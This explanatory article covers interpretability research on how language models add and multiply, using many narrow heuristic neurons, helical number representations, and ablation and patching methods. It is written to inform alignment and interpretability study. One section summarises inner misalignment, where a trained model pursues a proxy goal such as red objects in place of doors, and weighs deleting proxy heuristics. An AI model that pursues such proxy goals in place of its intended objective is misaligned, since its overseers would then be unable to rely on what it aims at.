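# Evidence that language models work by many narrow heuristics, and what it means for removing them

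## Heuristics, algorithms and the idea of removing one from a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the scores fit real text well. Nobody writes the procedure that the weights end up carrying out, so it stays unknown until someone investigates it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by finding out which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour.

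Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied basic arithmetic in four open models and concluded that the models reach correct answers with a "bag of heuristics", a large unordered collection of simple rules that each push the output a little. If other abilities work the same way, a rule that someone wants to cut out to improve a model may be part of what makes the model competent.

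### From tokens to a score

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or numbers. Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "47 + 38 =" reaches it as four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector becomes a running state, called the residual stream, that every layer updates by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another.

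Two kinds of parts add to the running state, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the position of the "=" sign can hold information about both 47 and 38. MLP layers work on one position at a time, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron compares the running state with a pattern fixed in its input weights and produces a number, its activation, which is large when the match is good. It then adds that activation times a fixed vector to the running state. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (*MechRL*, 2026).

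After the last layer, the model multiplies the running state at the final position by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Since every part adds to the same running state, the final score splits into shares. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out in full. For a single neuron, and leaving aside a rescaling step, it comes to

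neuron's share of the logit of token *t* = *a* × (**v** · **u**ₜ)

where *a* is the neuron's activation, **v** is the fixed vector that it adds, and **u**ₜ is the column of the output matrix that belongs to token *t*. A neuron whose vector lines up with the columns for 80 to 89 will therefore raise the scores of all those numbers whenever it is active. This counts only its direct share. The same neuron also changes the input of every later layer, and some neurons do most of their work that way.

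### One sum, three ways

A model that has memorised 47 + 38 has a link from that exact input to 85. The link doesn't help with 47 + 39, so a model that only memorised would need a separate link for every addition, which means 90,601 links for operands from 0 to 300 alone.

An algorithm here means one connected procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range. To add 47 and 38, the schoolbook algorithm adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The carry connects the steps, because the tens column can't be finished without a result from the units column. A network may learn a different algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood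 only in retrospect.

A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain outputs, without carrying out the full procedure. Nikankin and colleagues list several types, among them rules about numerical ranges, about remainders and about digits. Suppose a model has three such rules that apply to 47 + 38. The sizes of the two numbers put the answer somewhere between 70 and 100. One number ends in 7 and the other in 8, which favours answers ending in 5. Both numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, which favours answers that leave remainder 1. If each rule adds one point to the logit of every number it favours, the leading candidates score as follows (the figures are invented for illustration):

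| Candidate | Between 70 and 100 | Ends in 5 | Remainder 1 after division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 88 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 115 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No rule computes the sum, but 85 still gets the highest score, by one point. Without the remainder rule, it would tie with 75 and 95.

All three routes end at 85, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by measuring accuracy on familiar sums. The categories also overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe each heuristic neuron as a memorised rule and place the whole bag of heuristics somewhere between memorisation and an algorithm. A set of digit rules that passed a carry from one to the next would be the schoolbook algorithm. A bag of heuristics lacks such connections, and a researcher has to look inside the network to establish that they are missing.

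A model can also use more than one kind of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that memorised fragments and shallow heuristics can coexist in one model with compact circuits that capture a general principle. They rank these mechanisms in a hierarchy, with the general circuits at the top. They point to "grokking", in which a network apparently memorises its examples for much of training, then abruptly shifts to a solution that works on new ones. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens. Grokking shows that training can sometimes replace memorisation with a more general solution, without anyone deleting the memorised examples by hand. But Beckmann and Queloz do not expect the lower mechanisms to generally disappear from large language models, and they think the mixture matters for how far people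 should trust the output.

A shortcut is a heuristic based on a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. This rule works on the training photographs but fails on a fish in the sea, so an engineer would like to remove it.

### Switching parts off

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers interfere with it and see what changes. The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces the part's activity with zero or with its average over many inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averaging deletes only the information that varies across the inputs. A neuron averaged over thousands of additions may still indicate that the input is an addition, but not which numbers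 are being added. Zeroing removes both kinds of information, and can also push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, so that some of the damage comes from the method.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activity of, say, one MLP layer, and inserts it when the model runs on the Colosseum prompt. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer handles information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, so patching parts that deal only with the language or the type of question should have no effect.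 The choice of second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect.

The direction of the patch matters too. Inserting activity from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting normal activity into an altered run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy network to show why the two results can differ. If two parts can each produce the behaviour alone, disabling either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

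Real models contain backup parts. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Some attention heads copy the name into place, and when researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that had been doing little starts to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this kind of compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part was unimportant.

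A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that turns out to be causally responsible for a behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (*C* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

where *M* is the score of the correct answer (its logit divided by the highest logit) in the intact model, *C* is the same score with only the circuit working, and *E* is the score with every part ablated. If the intact model scores 1.0, the fully ablated one 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88 per cent.

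A faithfulness score is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. When they varied the procedure on published circuits, seemingly minor changes often shifted the scores a good deal. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several complementary checks because the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

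High faithfulness also doesn't show whether the circuit does anything else. A set of neurons might account for nearly all of a model's addition and be just as important for reading dates. Specificity, which is how much more an ablation harms the target task than other tasks, is a more useful measure for removal.

Ablating part of a model shows roughly what removing it would do. Setting a neuron's activity to zero on every input has the same effect as deleting the neuron's output weights. The main difference is that an engineer who deletes a part may then train the model further and repair some of the damage.

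### Proxies, and the proposal to delete them

People want to remove heuristics partly for ordinary engineering reasons, as with the fish and the fingers, and partly because they worry about what advanced AI systems will aim at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines the case where training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, searching through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the internal one, and training selects only for outputs that score well. The paper calls the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. Inner misalignment is the failure to close that gap, so that the trained model pursues something other than the objective it was trained on.

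Their simplest example is an agent that learns to reach the doors in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically and earn the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the second agent will still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

Redness here is a proxy, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but is not the goal itself. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxies. Training data often fit many objectives equally well, and most of those are wrong. A proxy can also take less computation than the intended goal. The most relevant reason here is that training improves a network by small local changes, so it tends to build parts that are immediately useful before parts that are useful only in combination with others. Pursuing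 a proxy may require fewer working parts than pursuing the goal and understanding how the proxy serves it. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an informal argument.

The early heuristics may be the source of the problem. Once a collection of shallow rules handles most training examples, few errors remain to drive the learning of a more accurate rule, so the shallow ones stay. If the network later develops a general ability to plan, rules that favour the proxies will already be in place, and the planning may end up directed at those proxies. This part of the argument is speculation about systems more capable than the small models in most interpretability experiments.

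The proposal is to find and delete a model's shallow heuristics while keeping its knowledge and problem-solving ability. Further training could then teach the model to use that ability for the intended goal, without interference from the old heuristics. Sharkey and colleagues list editing internal mechanisms among the aims of interpretability research, so the proposal is an ambitious version of something researchers already want to do.

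Two gaps separate it from the evidence on arithmetic. The first is that a rule that favours answers ending in 5 has no objective. By Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, a model that is only "a network of highly-tuned heuristics" is not an optimiser, so it cannot be misaligned in the inner sense. Experiments on sums can show how rules and competence coexist in a network, but they do not test whether goals are built the same way. The second gap is that "shallow" describes how a rule works, not whether the model can do without it. The remainder rule in the table above is as shallow as any, but it is the rule that separates 85 from 75.

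*Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model. In such cases, silencing the faulty mechanisms could in principle improve the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data while still learning the general task. In those models, however, the circuit for the general solution appeared to lie inside the circuit for the memorised exceptions, so trying to erase the memorised material could damage the reasoning it was built on.

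Whether removal can work therefore depends on whether the heuristic and the capability are separate in the network, so that the heuristic can be deleted while the capability remains. If they are not separate, it depends on how much useful ability the model would lose.

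## Switching off neurons in arithmetic

Arithmetic is good for testing whether heuristics can be separated from a capability, because every problem has one right answer and researchers can see which problems a model can no longer solve when they switch off a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues did this in four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. The models had no extra training on arithmetic and saw no worked examples. They had to give the answer as the next token, without writing out intermediate steps.

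Operands ranged from 0 to 300, and each answer had to be a single token, which capped answers at 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications right. Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right, and GPT-J is about as weak. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible using only problems that a model had answered correctly, so the results for the two weaker models describe a minority of cases.

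### From whole layers to 200 neurons

The search began with activation patching of single MLP layers and attention heads. The first prompt might be "226 − 68 =", with the answer 158, and the second, which supplies the replacement activity, "21 + 17 =", with the answer 38. If a part matters, patching it should make 158 less probable, 38 more probable, or both. Their measure of the effect combines the two changes:

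effect = ½ × [ (P\*(*r′*) − P(*r′*)) / P(*r′*) + (P(*r*) − P\*(*r*)) / P\*(*r*) ]

Here *r* is the right answer to the first prompt and *r′* is the right answer to the second. P is a probability before the patch, and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. The first fraction is then 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, the second is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, and the effect is 0.75. The rise of one percentage point counts twice as much as the fall of thirty because the formula measures relative change. The effect is therefore useful for ranking parts, but its value has no plain meaning. The ranking seems robust, since the same parts ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead of probabilities.

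Most of the computation happened in the MLP layers. In Llama3-8B, only six attention heads mattered for addition, subtraction and division, and only 20 for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the running state at each layer to find where the answer could be read. It succeeded only at the final position, the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. They concluded that the MLP layers in the second half of the network write the answer.

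The whole circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. Faithfulness is based on logits, so 0.96 is not the share of sums that the circuit alone gets right. If the correct answer has a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one has 20, the correct answer still scores 19.5 / 20 = 0.975, although the model would output the wrong number.

The researchers then patched single neurons in the middle and late layers. Very few had a large effect. For each operation, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to keep faithfulness high, which makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so more than half also serve another operation. Even within arithmetic, an engineer who deleted neurons to change how a model adds would often also change how it subtracts or multiplies.

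### What the neurons respond to

To find out what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation for every pair of operands and plotted the results on a square chart, with one operand on each axis. Many charts showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes, grids or diagonal bands, which the researchers sorted into five types.

| Type of heuristic | The neuron is active when | Example from Llama3-8B |
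|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with results divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | the digits fit a template | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result |
| Identical operands | both operands are the same | subtractions of a number from itself |
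| Multi-result | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They also looked at which numbers each neuron's output vector promotes. This separated direct heuristics from indirect ones. A direct heuristic depends on both operands and raises the logits of suitable answers. For instance, neuron 9208 in layer 31 is active for additions with results from about 240 to 270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are all between 250 and 259.

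An indirect heuristic usually depends on one operand and prepares information for later layers. For example, neuron 2956 in layer 16 is active in multiplications when the second operand is below 100 and ends in 1. The numbers it promotes most, such as 844, 873 and 985, have no obvious connection with the products of these multiplications. Anyone who judged the neuron by those numbers would take it for noise and might delete it, but patching shows that it matters for multiplication.

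An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. For example, the rule "the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 subtractions when the operands range from 0 to 300. The procedure takes the 4,216 subtractions for which a neuron is most active and counts how many of them the rule covers. (For direct heuristics, it first multiplies the activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer.) If the rule covers at least 60% of them, which is 2,530 subtractions here, the neuron counts as implementing the rule. A neuron can match several rules.

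By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues could not identify a pattern in the remaining 9 per cent. The threshold of 0.6 is lenient, since up to two fifths of a neuron's strongest prompts may fall outside the rule. The researchers chose it after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different values gave.

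### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

The first MLP layer processes each number separately. Its neuron 7101 is active for numbers above 100, so it is active at 226 but not at 68. Neuron 8969 is active for numbers that end in 8, so it is active at 68 but not at 226. Neurons like these add basic facts about each number to the running state. Attention heads then copy the contents of each position to the equals sign. A head in layer 2 copies the minus sign, one in layer 15 copies the 68, and one in layer 16 copies the 226.

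From this point the heuristic neurons can respond to both numbers at once. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the answer, 158, and the 30 other numbers in that range equally. Other neurons narrow the candidates. The first operand is even, which is one of the patterns on the researchers' list. The answer is also even, ends in 8, has a 5 in the tens place and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and their scheme has a heuristic for each of these properties.

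In an invented example, each active neuron adds 0.1 to the logits of certain numbers. Twenty neurons raise the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, fifteen raise those of numbers ending in 8, and ten raise those of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. The logit for 158 then gains 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5. Those for 168 and 178 gain 3.5, because these numbers lack only the 5, while 155 gains 3, and 58 and 258 gain 2.5 each. Removing any one neuron would reduce 158's lead of 1 by at most 0.1, but removing all ten tens-digit neurons would leave 158, 168 and 178 tied.

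This explanation doesn't fully explain how the network gets from two separate numbers to a signal about their difference. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has in effect already done a rough subtraction, or received one from an earlier layer, but the charts mainly show which problems activate it. Other researchers have tried to explain this step by proposing that the network represents numbers as points on a helix or as Fourier components. Nikankin and colleagues think the Fourier features are real but only part of the mechanism.

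### Removing a rule, and removing the support for one answer

A pattern on a chart could be a by-product that the model never uses, so two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics produce the answers.

The first experiment removed one heuristic at a time. For each, the researchers took 100 correctly answered sums to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't, and set every neuron matched to that heuristic to zero. On the sums to which it applies, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other sums. The neurons therefore contribute to the answers on the kinds of sums their labels describe.

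About two thirds of the affected sums still came out right. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some heuristics fail to respond to sums they ought to cover, so deleting them made no difference to those sums. Each answer also has support from several unrelated heuristics, and the rest are often enough to produce it when one is removed. Even so, a loss of 29 points is large for a rule that is only one of many.

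In the second experiment, the researchers took a single sum and listed the heuristics that should apply to it, given its operands and answer. They then zeroed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, zeroing the relevant neurons caused far more errors than zeroing the others. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

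This result is persuasive because both groups had the same number of neurons, all important for arithmetic, so general damage to the network can't explain the difference. The labels alone were also enough to identify neurons that the answer depended on, without anyone first measuring which neurons mattered for that particular sum.

Neither experiment shows that the heuristics are unordered, because a step-by-step algorithm would also fail if the neurons that carry out its steps were removed. The claim that the rules form a bag rests more on what the researchers saw when they sorted the neurons. They found many separate patterns, each changing the logits slightly, and no sign of one neuron passing a partial result, such as a carry, to the next. Discovering such a connection would weaken the claim without changing the result of either knockout.

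### Wrong answers and earlier versions of the model

If heuristics caused the model's mistakes, there might be bad ones to delete. To find out why Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. The failed sums had more matching neurons on average than the successful ones, which counted against their initial suspicion that too few heuristics supported the failed sums. But together, the heuristic neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly in the failed cases, either because some of them did not respond when they should have or because their output vectors favoured the right number only weakly.

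This gives an engineer little to remove, because the failures seem to come from too little support for the right answer, and deleting neurons can't add support. But the analysis measured only how strongly the neurons favoured the correct answer, not how strongly they favoured the wrong answer the model gave, so it could have missed a heuristic that strongly favours wrong answers. The sample was also small, and the researchers describe the difference as slight.

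Nikankin and colleagues also wanted to know whether Pythia-6.9B had used a different, better method earlier in training, before the heuristics displaced it. The model's developers published copies of it from throughout its 143,000 training steps. The researchers examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, going back to step 23,000, the earliest copy that performed well.

They found no trace of a second method. Some of the final heuristic neurons were already present in the earliest copy of the model, and their number grew steadily. Each intermediate copy also contained heuristic neurons that later dropped out of use, but the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total effect at each stage. Zeroing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly nothing in every copy, which would be surprising if a second method had been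 running alongside the heuristics.

Deleting shallow heuristics and keeping the competence underneath only works if there is a separate competence to keep, and Pythia's arithmetic seems to have none. The evidence for this is limited because Pythia is poor at arithmetic, and a model that gets 4 per cent of subtractions right is unlikely to contain a sound algorithm for subtraction. The experiments also tested each copy immediately after the ablation, so they don't show what the model might have learned in place of the heuristics with further training.

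### The same neurons in words and code

A neuron that matters for "226 − 68 =" might matter only for calculations in that notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The notation affected performance. Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of the multiplications in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in words.

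They ranked the neurons by their effect on each format, then looked for neurons shared by all three rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank further down the lists. So there seems to be a core of general arithmetic neurons, along with others that are more specific to one format. To remove neurons, they replaced activations with averages rather than zeros. Removing the shared core quickly reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core in the later MLP layers, with attention and the earlier layers intact, preserved most of the performance.

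They also tried to repair mistakes. When a model solved a calculation written as code but failed it when written in symbols, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Results for division were less consistent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

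Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures arise because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit. That fits the data, but the repair is less impressive than the percentages make it look, because these neurons already promote the correct answer by the later layers of the successful run. Copying their activity may just copy the answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that the neurons can deliver the answer in either format, but not what went wrong before the signal reached them.

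They then applied the matching procedure from the original study to each format separately. The labels agreed across formats much more often than chance would predict, but only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of labels in all three. The figure was 54 per cent for addition and about 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations. Most neurons kept some of their labels and gained or lost others. A label such as "results divisible by 8" therefore describes how a neuron behaves in a particular format, and may describe it less well in other formats.

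For removal, the fact that tasks share neurons matters more than how the neurons are labelled. Zeroing neurons because of what they do in bare sums would probably also harm performance on word problems and code that nobody had thought to test. Naganna and colleagues tested only arithmetic, so we can't tell from their results how far the damage would extend beyond it.

### Changing a single digit

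Changing a model's answer to another one chosen in advance is a more demanding test than spoiling it by zeroing neurons. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attempted this for addition, mainly in Llama3-8B, in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*. Zeroing the 320 neurons with the largest effects cut accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1.

Next they trained a small classifier to read the digits of the result from the activity of those 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for a final 6, then set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. Edits like this produced the intended last digit in 81.4 per cent of cases and the intended tens digit in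 68.1 per cent.

Control was much weaker elsewhere. In the hundreds place, it worked 39 per cent of the time, even with 100 neurons. For the last digit, it worked 49 per cent of the time in the smaller Llama3.2-3B and 42 per cent in Llama3-70B. Success also depended on the digits involved. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95 per cent of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30 per cent of the time. Independent rules for each digit would not obviously produce this pattern, and Du and colleagues suggest that it may come from the helical representation of numbers.

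Two of their results matter for removal. First, when they zeroed only the neurons most important for one digit, accuracy collapsed on sums with that digit in the answer and fell mildly on the others, so the neurons for different patterns are fairly separable, though not completely. They attribute the side effects to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Second, manipulation fixed 213 of the 388 sums in which the model got the last digit wrong. This works by pushing the model towards a chosen digit, so it is of practical use only to someone who already knows the right one.

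Du and colleagues tried to reuse the original labelling method with digit heuristics of their own, but it labelled only 66 of the 320 neurons, about a fifth, compared with the 91 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap must come from the shorter list of heuristics, which covered digits of the result and left out ranges, most remainders and everything about the operands. Even so, their classifier identified the digits from the same neurons with over 90 per cent accuracy. Du and colleagues conclude that a neuron's strongest responses show only part of what it does. If so, someone who used labels to choose which neurons to delete would miss many that contribute to the unwanted rule and misjudge others.

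### How far the labels can be trusted

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined heuristics by patterns that people could recognise, and that the model's own divisions may be different. A neuron that responds to operands between 105 and 205 goes into the category "100 to 200" because that is the nearest interval on the list. This mismatch hardly matters for describing a model, but it could matter for editing one, because the edit affects everything the neuron does, including what the label leaves out.

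Another limit is that these models read 226 as a single token, whereas the schoolbook algorithm works on digits. A model that reads 2, 2 and 6 as separate tokens might learn something closer to that algorithm. Both Nikankin et al. and Du et al. raise this possibility.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, both in models that read a whole number at once and in Gemma 2 9B, which reads single digits. In one test, the model had to add 347 and 231, which makes 578. The researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which makes 773, and the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

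Baeumel and colleagues see this as evidence of structured computation that goes beyond heuristics. It does suggest that the neurons are organised into groups, but it is compatible with a collection of heuristics sorted by digit. The groups work in parallel and independently of one another, and the main experiments avoided sums with carries, where one digit has to affect the next. The groups included about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer, on average, compared with the 1.5 per cent that sufficed for high faithfulness in the original study. The two figures measure different things, since the first counts neurons that carry information about a digit and the second counts neurons that the model needs. Still, a digit rule that leaves traces in more than half of a layer would be hard to remove completely.

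### One step and many steps

In all these experiments, the model answers in one step, outputting a number after a single pass through its layers. Models can also write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the input for the next.

Heuristics can achieve more when a model writes out intermediate steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit number. To work out 7 × 46, a model can write 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 × 10 = 280, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 280 + 42 = 322. Each line is easy enough for a bag of heuristics. The order of the lines is an algorithm, and the written text carries the partial results from one line to the next. Researchers failed to find this connection among the neurons. The same paper cites abundant evidence that language models generally fail at multi-digit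 multiplication when they can't write such steps.

A model that works in many steps can therefore get past the limits of one-step heuristics, but the reliability of each step still matters. If a calculation has 20 steps, each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the whole calculation is right 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 36 per cent. A deletion that lowered a model's accuracy on simple sums by four points could therefore do much more harm to long calculations, unless the model checked its work or used a calculator.

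In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues thought that making models better at mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. They doubted that later adjustments would be enough, such as activation steering, which adds a vector to the running state while the model is in use. Models have improved very fast since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The agents could search the literature and write and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems, at an average cost of under three dollars each, and solved 46 without web search.

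These problems take many steps. One is to calculate a quantity from the theory of black holes. The expected solution is to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a program to solve them numerically and interpret the output. Much of the arithmetic happens in ordinary software, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra adds numbers internally by a better method than Llama3-8B does. A model could in principle do all of this with a bag of heuristics behind each step. But the result does show that we can't infer a limit on a model's mathematical ability from the way it answers "226 − 68 =".

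Researchers do not know what happens inside such a model over a whole solution. The studies of arithmetic examined how a model produces one token, while GPT-6 Astra wrote about 920,000 tokens for the 50 problems, or some 18,000 for each. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that tracing full circuits through long written reasoning takes a lot of computation, and that recent work has not overcome this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow. The internal mechanisms of the strongest current models remain unmapped, so it is an open question whether their reasoning relies on many small rules, as Llama's arithmetic does.

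## Studies that find orderly structure in addition

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that an unordered combination of many separate rules explains most of a model's accuracy in arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers by a single connected method, much like turning the hand of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues studied the first two models as well as Llama3-8B, a close relative of the third, so the two groups explain much the same networks in different ways.

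### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on each whole number from 0 to 360 by itself and recorded the running state after the first layer. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into regular waves, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it indicates the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates odd from even. The states for 0 to 99 also lay in order along a nearly straight line.

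A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spring. The researchers proposed that the model represents each number with four circles that share one line:

helix(*a*) = **C** · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

Here **C** is a matrix that turns the nine quantities in brackets into a vector in the running state. The researchers fitted a separate **C** for each layer.

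To test whether the model uses the helix, and not just whether the helix fits its vectors well, they used activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted a vector for the right number, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the model's own vector raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. A nine-dimensional summary from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and assumes nothing about numbers, raised it by 6.13. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

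Two controls support this result. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any ordering. Removing the helix's directions from the running state did about as much damage as removing the number's whole vector. The helix did less well on some other tasks, and PCA beat it on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0.

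The circles may protect the model from small errors. When the researchers added numbers using only a straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations, fewer than 20 per cent of sums were correct, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. The line fitted almost perfectly, but a slight inaccuracy can turn an answer of 85 into 84 or 86.

### Adding by rotation

On the circle with period 10, 47 is seven tenths of a turn and 38 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.47 of a turn plus 0.38 makes 0.85, the position of 85. Schoolbook addition needs a carry because it adds each column separately, but here the entire number is placed on each circle, so neither rotation needs one.

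Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on toy networks. They divide it into four steps in GPT-J, whose layers run from 0 to 27:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*.
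4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into logits.

The main evidence for the third step is that a helix for *a* + *b* can replace the running state at the last position. The helix has only nine dimensions, but at some layers it restored the answer better than a 27-dimensional PCA. The components involved can also be grouped fairly well by role. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of those carry the operands, five turn the sum into logits, and four do some of both.

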